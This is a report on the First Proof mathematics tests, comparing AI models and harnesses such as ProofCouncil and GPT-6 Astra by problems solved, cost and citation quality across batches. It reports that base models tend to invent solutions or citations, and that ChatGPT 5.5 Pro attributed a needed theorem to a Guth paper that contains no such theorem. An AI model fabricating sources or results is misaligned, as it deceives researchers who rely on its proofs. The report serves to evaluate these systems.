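ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best of the four. It mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro and occasionally called other models. Abouzaid and colleagues passed six of its answers. It returned nothing on the sixth problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and they found it plausible that it would otherwise have solved it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved that problem alone, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem.

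Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits ProofCouncil with six or seven passing answers and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five, giving ranges because some answers were borderline. The published verdicts add up to six for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

| System | Batch | Solved | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | 5 | $117 |
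| ProofCouncil | June | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | June | 5 | $4,799 |
| Princeton Momus | June | 1 | About $1,014 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 7 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | October | 9 | $1,888 |
| Humanize (Kimi K3) | October | 0 | About $2,000 |

These figures are better evidence about harnesses than anything from February, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro faced the same questions alone and as the main component of two harnesses. ProofCouncil solved two problems that the model had failed on its own, the third and the fifth, at about 27 times the cost. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the model and solved exactly the same five problems. A harness can therefore help a good deal, but simply paying for more calls does not guarantee it. (Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and technical faults corrupted part of its run, so its single success is a poor guide to that approach.)

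Harnesses help partly by making a model keep working. According to Scientific American, a basic model given an unsolved problem tends to say that the problem is too hard or to invent a solution or a citation. Developers respond by having other models check the work and send it back. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro already combines several models in this way, so models and harnesses are not clearly distinct.

ProofCouncil also spent heavily without reaching a solution. Its most expensive attempt, at $951, was on the fourth problem, which no system solved. It made clear that its answer was incomplete, and the referees found some real progress in it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent $10 on the same problem. It cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

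The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the work behind the sixth problem, yet two systems gave essentially flawless solutions. Guth estimated that the fourth had taken him about two weeks, during which he spent a third of his working time on it. The seventh, which all four systems solved, had taken its authors a few hours.

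### New questions in October

In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36 in total, or about $5 per solution. ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. First Proof reports that every problem received at least one correct solution, setting aside faults in citation and exposition.

ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost another $1,852. The harness may not account for all of the improvement, because First Proof lists GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google among ProofCouncil's components, as well as GPT-6 Astra. Referees found adequate citations in seven of ProofCouncil's ten answers, compared with four of ten for GPT-6 Astra alone. ProofCouncil's writing was still weak, and a third of its answers had negative average scores for exposition.

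The gap between systems was very wide. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems. It is built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All of its answers contained major errors, and the reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the two models in the February runs. They based this comparison on experience, since GPT-5.2 Pro did not take the October test. Still, it suggests that the February finding fairly described at least one current system eight months later, even though the best public systems now did much better.

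### Comparing the batches

The scores for OpenAI's public models rose from two solved questions to five and then seven, but they do not measure quite the same thing, so the rise is not clear evidence of steady progress. Each batch had new questions, and the limit on the length of the human proof rose from five pages to eight and then twelve. The organizers screened the June questions more strictly than the February ones. They also introduced a new scoring system in October. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches for this reason.

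The February score also counts the best of about four answers from two companies' models, while the later scores in the table count one answer per question from one system. The closest June equivalent is the total for all four systems, which was seven.

With only ten questions in a batch, chance also affects the comparison. If the seven successes from February and ChatGPT's June run had fallen at random among the 20 questions, February would have had two or fewer about 17% of the time. For the nine successes from February and GPT-6 Astra's October run, the figure is about 3.5%. The increase from two to five could therefore easily be luck, while the increase from two to seven probably is not. Longer proofs, stricter screening and a single answer per question would also tend to lower the later scores, so the improvement is more likely to be real, though its exact size is unknown.

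By late 2026, unreleased models had gone well beyond questions of this kind. On 6 October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which gives an internal model's results on a broad range of open problems. Leech and colleagues report full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, and proofs for 90 of the 500 problems on an AI-made list of the most important in mathematics.
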